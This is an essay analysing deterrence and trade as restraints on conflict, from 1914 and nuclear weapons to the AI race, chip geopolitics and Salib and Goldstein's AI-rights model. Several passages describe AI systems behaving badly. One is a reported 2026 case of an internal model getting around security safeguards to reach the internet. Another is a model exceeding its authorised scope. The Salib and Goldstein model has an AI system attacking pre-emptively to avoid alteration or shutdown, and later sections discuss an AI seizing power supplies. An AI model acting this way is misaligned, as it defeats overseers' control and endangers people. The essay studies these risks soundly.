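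By the late 1960s both superpowers had a second-strike capability, meaning each could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. They relied partly on submarines, which an enemy could not expect to find and sink all at once. Waiting was dangerous under Germany's war plan in 1914, but it is much safer for a government with missile submarines at sea. Such a government also has less reason to start a preventive war, since it can still threaten to destroy a rival that has become more powerful. In the earlier example of the two rivals, war became worse than conceding the whole prize once the losses were large enough, and nuclear weapons raise the losses past that point.

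Second-strike forces cannot explain all of the peace, however. The United States had the only atomic bombs until 1949 and a large lead for more than a decade afterward, so it might have gained from attacking early. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. President Truman's government disowned the speech.

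Nuclear weapons have not prevented smaller wars either. The Soviet Union and China skirmished on their border in 1969, when both had the bomb, and India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested theirs. Some strategists think that fear of the largest war makes small ones safer to start. Jervis doubted that second-strike forces would be enough to keep peace between states that found their situation intolerable.

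### Did the peace need the bomb?

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, published in the same issue as Jervis's article, the political scientist John Mueller argued that there would probably have been no third world war even without the bomb. People remembered a war that had killed some 50 million, and the United States and the Soviet Union had both come out of it with most of what they wanted. Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over invasion, and both sides believed that a small war could easily grow into an intolerable one.

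Mueller thought the Second World War had taught Stalin to fear American industry. During the war the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and more than half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier, while also fighting Japan and supplying its other allies. Even if Soviet armies had overrun Western Europe, they could not have stopped the Americans from building up their forces across the ocean and coming back, as they did after Pearl Harbor. On this account, Bloch's argument did not depend on nuclear weapons, because the prospect of another long war between industrial states was enough to deter governments that had been through two.

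Mueller compared nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to jumping from the fifth, and said that anyone even slightly content with life would do neither. Jervis replied that most people in the defeated countries survived the Second World War and that many later prospered. He added that a conventional war could be short, as Germany showed in 1940 and Israel in 1967. Most American officials believed for years that the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe at low cost. Without nuclear weapons, a government might eventually have persuaded itself that it had found a way to win quickly.

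Mueller's argument is weakest on 1914. He wrote that the men who started the war thought they could avoid a war of attrition, but Moltke had warned the Kaiser of a long and exhausting struggle and still urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise against Russia. If the fear of attrition did not stop Moltke, it might not have stopped every Soviet and American government for forty years. Mueller is more convincing when he argues that the superpowers were content, because neither had a grievance it could have hoped to settle by a world war. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences calls his claim a counterfactual that nobody can prove either way. The bomb probably did help to keep the peace, but other conditions also helped a good deal, and they may not be present among rivals over AI.

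### Luck and statistics

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an American spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error. President Kennedy had feared such a mistake more than he feared Soviet intentions. "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word," he said. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. As Jervis points out, knowing that such errors can happen makes leaders more careful, but either incident could have led to war.

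A long run of peace is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The world would still have had about a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. Even at 3 per cent a year, the chance would have been nearly 10 per cent. The record rules out a very high annual risk, but it is compatible with a risk that would alarm most people.

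In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) used records of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to test whether the pattern of war changed after 1945. A later chapter on the same data, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), reports that a new war began every 1.91 years on average, and that battle deaths per war ranged from 1,000 to more than 16 million, the toll of the Second World War. The largest wars are so rare, and so much larger than the rest, that long quiet spells can occur by chance even if the underlying risk stays the same. Clauset built models in which the risk never changed, and found that both the violence of 1914–45 and the calm after it were fairly ordinary results. He calculated that the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

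In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller likewise found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate into very large ones. But in 2020 Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård applied a different model to much the same records and found that wars did become less deadly, most likely from 1950.

Clauset's result neither proves nor rules out the nuclear explanation. His test detected no change, but with so few very large wars it could have missed a substantial one. His records also mix wars between great powers with wars between small states that had no nuclear weapons, so the totals could hide an effect on a handful of countries. University of Colorado Boulder (2018) quotes him as saying that human agency certainly shapes particular events, though he thinks the international system limits its effect in the long run.

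### Is the danger of AI plain enough?

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could take over most work that requires human thought. They expect superintelligence to follow, which would be far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many of those building these systems warn that criminals could use them to make weapons, or that people could lose control of them. Some people hope that developers and governments will hold back simply because the danger is obvious.

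The danger from AI is less obvious than the danger from nuclear weapons was after Hiroshima. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on that scale, and well-informed people disagree about whether one is likely. People who think superintelligence is impossible have no reason to fear it, and Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* notes that influential people in China seem more inclined than Americans to doubt that today's methods will ever produce it.

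Fear works best against acts that people know to be ruinous. A president who orders a nuclear attack knows roughly what will happen, but a company could train a dangerous AI system by accident while believing that its precautions were sufficient. Fear does less to prevent mistakes like this, and developers in a hurry will probably make more of them.

Governments have never had a commercial reason to fight a small nuclear war, but each more capable AI model brings its maker customers and may bring its country a military advantage, so a company or country that holds back gives up some benefit each time.

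If people lost control of a superintelligence, the danger would be more like that of nuclear war than that of the war of 1914, because it would threaten the system's makers and their governments as much as everyone else. Deliberate misuse of a model, however, might mainly hurt people other than those responsible, much as the war of 1914 first hurt people who had not chosen it.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

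Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) do not rely on developers' good sense. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that no great power would sit by while a rival built a system that could dominate it. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project first, so neither would make a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other. The argument needs four premises:

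1. Governments understand that a superintelligence in one country's hands would threaten the survival of the others.
2. They can see one another's projects well enough to know when one is getting close.
3. They can disable a rival's project, and the rival believes that they would.
4. Both sides know roughly which steps would provoke an attack.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM works only if the important people already believe in it, and cites Kennedy's remark that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones. This may be true of the agencies, but a head of government would have to risk war over a forecast about a machine that does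 not exist yet. Governments are capable of this. German leaders accepted a risk of war in 1914 partly because they expected the Russian army to be much stronger by 1917. That precedent helps the case for MAIM, but it is also worrying because the risk they took led to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the data centres for the most advanced models are too large and too hot to hide easily, and that most companies guard their secrets poorly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of such models altogether, answers in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that seeing a building does not tell a foreign government what the model inside can do. It notes that developers cannot reliably predict the abilities of their own next model, and that a model may gain new ones after its main training. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states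 the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it would need the inspections to detect.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined rival. In war games the MIRI author had seen, the United States and China secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. The RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose rivals destroy its project, so it might as well try.

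Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every attempt. A state that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and pressing on would reveal its intentions. Both points are reasonable, but they do not fully answer the objection. Nuclear deterrence threatens cities that a country already has, whereas sabotage of an AI project threatens only a gain it hopes to make. To deter a government that wants that gain badly enough, its rivals would have to threaten something else as well, which MIRI warns would make escalation much more likely. Attacks on a programme can also make a government more determined to pursue it. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme.

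Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observes that nuclear deterrence has a clear threshold, which is a nuclear attack. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold at the point where large numbers of AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave rivals time to act. MIRI thinks that step could be much faster, and adds that automation grows gradually, so a developer could approach the threshold in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

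Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The example only partly fits, because a national blackout would be obvious, but people outside an AI company might not notice when its researchers stopped checking the AI's work.

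Hendrycks and Khoja also say that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, since MAIM rests on pre-emption instead of retaliation. This is fair, but it makes MAIM look more like 1914. A state can avoid retaliation under MAD by not attacking, whereas under MAIM its rivals may attack because of what its engineers are about to build. The reason is the same commitment problem that Fearon saw in the events of 1914. Hendrycks and Khoja write that American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. German leaders had similar doubts about what Russia would do with its new railways and larger army. Hendrycks and Khoja allow that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

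They argue that a race would create this danger with or without MAIM, and that inspections and an agreed series of warnings would reduce it. They are right about where the danger comes from, and their remedy has a partial precedent. MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to attack, unlike second-strike forces, which keep the peace by surviving one. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles by limiting their defences against them, in a treaty that lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But both countries already had secure nuclear forces when they signed it, and each could use satellites to check whether the other was cheating.

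Even a working regime might not last, because *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better hardware and algorithms will undermine it. Delaney, who reviewed the whole debate, gave a 70 per cent chance that China would come to expect a near-total loss of power from an American superintelligence. If it did, he gave a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out sabotage severe enough to delay American work by at least six months and, if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of the whole sequence is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are one person's guesses, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is plausible.

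### When losing looks worse than ruin

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that fear of catastrophe will not stop the AI race. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's victory more. Each accepts the risk as part of competing, because a catastrophe would harm both sides but only the winner would gain the prize. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" as an example of the same reasoning.

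Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) formalize the choice further in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, each of two countries decides whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to hurry and neglect safety. Exactly one country develops AGI first, and a hurried AGI is more dangerous.

Suppose, for illustration, that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If only one country hurries, it is sure to win. Otherwise, each has an even chance. A hurried AGI does the same damage to both countries. The table gives the average result for one country.

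| Damage from a hurried AGI | Both careful | It hurries alone | Only its rival hurries | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

When the damage is 2, a country does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, so both hurry and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had been careful. When the damage is 6, a country does better by being careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but it still does better by hurrying if it expects its rival to hurry. Abraham and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that when the danger outweighs the advantage of coming first, countries may still race but cooperation becomes more stable.

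The Lowy Institute article assumes that coming second is fatal. If coming second were worth −10 in this example instead of 2, a country would want to hurry, even against a careful rival, until the damage passed 10 rather than 4. The article is right that fear of defeat can outweigh a strong fear of ruin. But it goes too far when it says that states will race however likely catastrophe is, because it treats the risk as fixed. A country that hurries adds to the risk, and beyond some level it would rather be careful if it could be sure its rival would be too.

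Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma. They argue that anyone who wants to race because superintelligence could overpower a great military should also expect it to be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control. They think states could make a ban work by checking compliance, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from ordinary commercial AI. MIRI's point about broad abilities counts against this, since a company that makes a model better at programming for its customers also makes it more useful for AI research.

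How bad it would be to come second depends largely on whether the first country's lead would be permanent. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, and Delaney reports the argument that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon a rival owned. If a country kept enough of them to retaliate, coming second would be unpleasant but not fatal. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares the competition partly to a marathon, in which avoiding damaging accidents matters as well as speed.

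Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever a rival's AI might do, instead of trying to win the race or restrict progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines similar resilience with mutual restraint, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. These proposals come closest to an AI equivalent of second-strike capability, because a country that can survive a rival's lead has less reason to race or attack. They would help less if a superintelligence escaped everyone's control.

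### Restraint and racing in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that version 3.0 dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception fits the race model, since a careful company has the most to lose by pausing when a rival is close behind or ahead.

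On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its more capable models later that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The company said the pause hurt it competitively. Reuters reported in late September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

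The American government was less willing to slow down. That month President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January at the earliest. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company wanted to address safety and security concerns. Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research to make later ones more capable. On the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which society would raise only as safeguards improved.

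Both companies have given up only a little so far. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller internal research projects continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees as well.

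The Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, lists more objections. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement, and its share price rose 16 per cent that day. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks slower development would suit the companies because each new model costs so much more than the last. Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hold back its competitors. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would lose chip orders in a slowdown, disagrees that the industry needs one. Tsar Nicholas also stood to save money when he called the Hague conference. A pause with a financial motive can still be worthwhile, but it is weaker evidence of fear.

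The companies doubt that voluntary restraint will be enough. OpenAI wants common standards so that cautious firms do not lose ground to reckless ones. It has also asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, since competition law might treat it as a cartel. Amodei wants Congress to require outside testing and to limit how fast AI can improve itself. He suggests a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve its successors. An American law would solve the problem between American firms, but not between the United States and China.

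They also lack an agreed way to measure the danger. OpenAI suggested tracking how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes comparisons difficult. If companies in the same country struggle to compare their models, rival governments will find it even harder to agree on a threshold for sabotage.

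OpenAI stopped in September after something had gone wrong. Amodei insisted that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, which makes it the better example of people holding back from a danger they had only foreseen. He said the company would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

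## Economic integration as a restraint in the age of AI

Rivals might avoid conflict because they would lose business, as well as because they fear catastrophe. Two different arguments for peace start from this loss. Supporters of the "silicon shield" think that the United States and China depend too heavily on Taiwan's chip factories, and on each other, to go to war. The lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that AI systems able to own property and make contracts would gain more from trading with people than from attacking them. History offers some tests of the claim about governments, but nobody has been able to test the claim about AI systems.

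### Who depends on Taiwan

Taiwan has had its own government since 1949, but China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The journalist Craig Addison coined the term "silicon shield" in 2000 for the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it because an invasion would cut off a supply that both China and the United States need.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. In 2025 it took about 70 per cent of the money spent on contract chipmaking. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI models, but it owns no chip factories and relies mainly on TSMC to make them. China spent about $385 billion on imported chips in 2024, more than it spent on crude oil, and Taiwan was one of its largest suppliers. Taiwan imports more than nine-tenths of its energy, and TSMC buys its most important machines from the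 Dutch company ASML, the only company that makes them. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its yearly output.

An invader of Taiwan could not expect to capture a working chip industry. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories unable to run, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Brooks had made the same argument about advanced economies in general. But China's leaders wanted Taiwan before it made any chips, so Mahan's objection to Angell, that governments seldom fight for money, applies here. The loss of the factories matters only as one of the losses a war would bring.

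Trade between China and the United States is a weaker restraint than it used to be. The two countries traded about $415 billion of goods in 2025, down from $582 billion the year before. The 2025 total was about 7 per cent of American goods trade, whereas Britain and Germany each did 10 per cent or more of their trade with the other in 1913.

These shares understate how much damage a break in trade could do. According to the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), about two-thirds of world trade in manufactures consists of components, and many components have only a few makers. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. In May 2025 Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it was short of these magnets, which account for a tiny part of a car's price.

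Some people who worry about war in Asia have cited 1914. At Davos in January 2014, Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, compared Japan and China to Britain and Germany, which had also traded heavily before they fought. Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) compares China's rise with Germany's before 1914. Bennett School does not mention 1914, and none of these writers made the comparison between trade shares in 2025 and 1913.

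### How governments are weakening the shield

In October 2022 the American government banned the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of many machines for making them. The ban also covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American tools. Chinese companies that cannot legally buy Taiwan's best chips have less to lose if the factories stop, while their American rivals would lose most of their supply. A war might therefore set back American AI more than Chinese AI, and the Chinese government could count this as a gain if it feared losing the AI race. China would still lose the ordinary Taiwanese chips that go into its cars, phones and exports.

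In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the writer and film-maker Charles Ferguson (2026) argues that the controls have failed, that American and European firms undermined them, and that China now has a self-sustaining AI industry. He probably understates the controls' effect. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem, rather than money. Chinese firms that evade the controls by smuggling chips still depend on TSMC, but they would stop depending on it if the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. Copeland's point about Japan in 1941 applies here too, since a state that expects others to cut it off has less trade to protect by keeping the peace.

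The United States is also trying to depend less on Taiwan for chips. Congress voted $39 billion in 2022 to subsidise chip factories at home, and TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, where its first plant is already making advanced chips. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, proposed that American factories should make half of the chips Americans use. Taiwan's government rejected that split, and its rules keep TSMC's newest methods on the island. The Arizona plants make sense as insurance, but Taiwan's chip industry will protect the island less if its customers can buy elsewhere, because an American president would then lose less by letting Taiwan fall.

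Dependence also gives governments a means of coercion, which Farrell and Newman call weaponised interdependence. In April 2025, after the United States raised its tariffs, China began to require export licences for several rare earths, and in October it announced much wider controls. President Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. At the end of the month he and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States lowered some tariffs. Each government had shown that it could hurt the other, and each backed down, as the theory of interdependence predicts. But the dispute was about tariffs and licences, and both governments could settle it without giving up much. Meanwhile, the American Defense Department had become the largest shareholder in a rare-earth mining company, to make any similar Chinese threat less effective in future.

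### Chip sales and talks in 2026

Bennett School notes that American policy on chip exports to China has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with export rules. That summer it allowed them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 per cent, and the Commerce Department issued rules for such sales in January 2026.

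By then the Chinese government was also restricting the chip trade. It discouraged companies from buying the H20 and at first kept the H200 out, because it wanted them to use Chinese chips. HotHardware reported in August 2026 that Nvidia forecast $108 billion in revenue for the next quarter and assumed no data-centre sales to China. Both governments now seem willing to give up some of this trade to become less dependent on it.

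The two governments have at least agreed to talk about AI. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden said that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The Express Tribune reported that China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Neither side had accepted a limit on its AI development.

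Some people have suggested lifting the chip export controls in exchange for a safety treaty. Charles Ferguson calls this unwise because governments can hide or falsify software and training data, so nobody could reliably check compliance. A government could also stop cooperating once it had the chips. Selling them in small batches, with an inspection before each one, would reduce that risk, but governments could still hide or falsify software and data during inspections.

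### Salib and Goldstein's model

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider conflict between humanity and AI systems. The systems they describe can plan strategically, have goals that partly conflict with people's, and might win a fight with humanity but could not be sure of it. Under present law, the developer owns such a system and may alter or delete it. The developer also has a commercial reason to do so, since a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. A system that expected to be altered or deleted would have a reason to attack first, and to attack anyone who might help its owner.

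In their model, an attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so switching off an AI system counts as one.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the AI does, people get more by attacking. The same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each.

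Salib and Goldstein think that several obvious remedies would fail. Threatening to punish an AI system does little if it already expects to be deleted. People and AI systems could sign a promise not to fight, but no court would survive to enforce it against the winner. A right not to be switched off would constrain people whenever they wanted to switch a system off, so the system would expect them to repeal it. If people also expected AI to become more powerful, they would have a reason to attack while they still could. Salib and Goldstein cite the First World War as arguably a preventive war of this kind.

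They propose instead giving AI systems the rights that companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides gain from it. An attack would end these deals, each of which is worth 3 to each side in the model. After 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would have brought.

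Peace would still not be certain, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it doesn't. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, as evidence that people intend to cooperate. They would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on systems improving their own abilities without human oversight. If a system broke the rules, a court could take its money as punishment, which is impossible while the system owns nothing. They would not give AI systems a right to privacy or to copy themselves.

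The figure of 1,667 assumes that a deal in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write in a note that discounting the future would generally just mean more deals are needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. Trade can overtake a successful attack only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent a deal. Such a low discount may be realistic if the two sides make deals every day, but an AI system would also have to discount for the chance that people will break off trade or that their work will lose its value.

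The model also favours trade because it lets trade create wealth indefinitely but gives a successful attacker a single payoff of 5,000. An AI that had taken over the world's factories and power stations could go on using them, so the model should have compared the continuing income from trade with the continuing income from conquest.

### Would people have anything to sell?

Trade can continue only while people have something useful to AI systems. People could sell land or machines for a time, but Salib and Goldstein accept that peace would eventually depend on the value of human work. They expect people to remain better at some tasks for longer than many assume. Once people are no longer better at any task, their argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job if your time is worth more elsewhere.

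Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its computers, because using computing power to steer repair robots would leave less for finding primes.

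This works only if keeping people alive does not use up whatever the AI is short of. People do not need AI chips, so an AI short of chips could still employ them. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They also concede that their plan would not restrain an AI so powerful that it could win a war with almost no losses.

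*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage shows who should do which task to produce the most, but not that the pay will be enough to live on. An AI might even lose by accepting human work for free if it had to check and correct all of it. A reader commenting on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compared hiring people to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients.

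### Trading or taking

The main objection is that comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than theft. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) gives the example of two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades extra buns for hot dogs, it needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

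Both countries gain from trade, but Freedonia saves only one hour of work. If it forced the Sylvanians to hand over 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, it would save all 26 hours. Robbery would therefore save Freedonia more work than trade as long as the force took less than 25 hours.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces the mistake to the economist David Ricardo's original account of trade between England and Portugal, which assumed that either country could refuse to trade and live on its own. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want the Portuguese to do the work they were relatively best at, but he could keep what they produced.

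Yudkowsky's historical example is the European seizure of Native American land. A comment on *Comparative advantage and AI* objects that Europeans and Native Americans traded a great deal. They did, but this supports Yudkowsky, because trade did not protect the Cherokee of the American south-east once their land was worth more to settlers than the trade. The Cherokee had traded with settlers for more than a century, and many owned farms. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their land, but settlers still wanted it for cotton and gold. In 1838 the American army forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

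In addition to their argument from comparative advantage, Salib and Goldstein argue that taking things by force uses up resources, so both sides would prefer some deal to a war, as in Fearon's example of two states dividing $100. *AI alignment through comparative advantage* makes a similar argument from the losses a takeover would involve, but concedes that a highly superintelligent system would not have to worry about them. The two sides of this debate therefore disagree mainly about how large those losses would be, and for how long.

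### When peace stops paying

The stronger side does better by keeping the peace if its gain from trade is greater than the value of what it could seize minus its losses from seizing it. Suppose that people own mines, power stations and factories that would be worth 100 to an AI over the whole period it cares about, if someone keeps them running. Trade with people is worth 40 to it over the same period. If it attacks, people stop working, and it can run only the property that its own machines can operate. As the machines improve, the AI can run more of what it seizes and has less need to trade.

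| Human work the AI can replace | Gain from trade | Value of seized property | Gain from seizure if it costs 50 | Gain from seizure if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | −50 | −20 |
| 25 per cent | 30 | 25 | −25 | 5 |
| 50 per cent | 20 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| 75 per cent | 10 | 75 | 25 | 55 |
| All | 0 | 100 | 50 | 80 |

If seizure costs 50, the AI does better by trading until it can replace about 64 per cent of human work. If better weapons cut the cost to 20, that threshold falls to about 43 per cent. The AI would still be profiting from trade at these thresholds, by about 14 and 23 respectively, so it could have reason to attack even while comparative advantage held. Peace is safe at every level of AI capability only if seizure costs at least 100, the value of all the property. Even if trade stayed worth 40 as the machines improved, an AI facing a cost of 50 would do better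 to attack once it could replace more than 90 per cent of human work.

Salib and Goldstein cite a 2013 study by Saumitra Jha that fits this reasoning. Jha found less religious violence in Indian towns where Hindus and Muslims had traded for centuries. He attributed this to the Muslim merchants' links with markets across the Indian Ocean, which their Hindu neighbours could neither copy nor seize. If AI developers achieved their aim, human work would no longer be hard to copy.

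Angell's argument fits the top row of the table. He held that a conqueror could not take a people's wealth, because it consisted largely of their work and their trust in one another. Neither Salib and Goldstein nor Yudkowsky makes this comparison with Angell, but it shows how much their dispute depends on whether a conqueror still needs the conquered. Germany needed the French after 1940, and it found ways to keep them working and take much of what they produced. An AI that could threaten people as effectively would gain something from seizure even in the top row. An AI that could run the factories itself, and had no use for dividends or bank deposits, would not need people's work or trust.

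### Protecting the bargain

Salib and Goldstein suggest deterring seizure with an off-switch, which need not be perfect to make an attack risky, and a system that would cripple AI chip production if people were about to lose. In 2021, the strategists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris similarly proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. Such a threat deters only an attacker that believes people would carry it out and that still needs new chips.

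An off-switch is hard to reconcile with the rights meant to make it unnecessary. Some experts fear that a court would forbid its use on a system with legal rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already settle conflicts between human rights, and could balance an AI's rights against public safety in the same way. This is reasonable for a dispute that can wait for a hearing, but a system spreading through computer networks might be impossible to shut down by the time a judge ruled. If officials could shut it down first and justify the decision later, the system would have less reason to trust its rights.

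*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give AI systems ownership of the computers they need and of their own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. These rights would be as secure as a person's right over their own body. The paper argues that a very powerful AI might respect this arrangement because the same rules would protect it from other AI systems. But AI systems could protect one another's property without protecting people's. Similarly, American settlers in the 1830s used courts and title deeds to divide up the land they had taken from the Cherokee.
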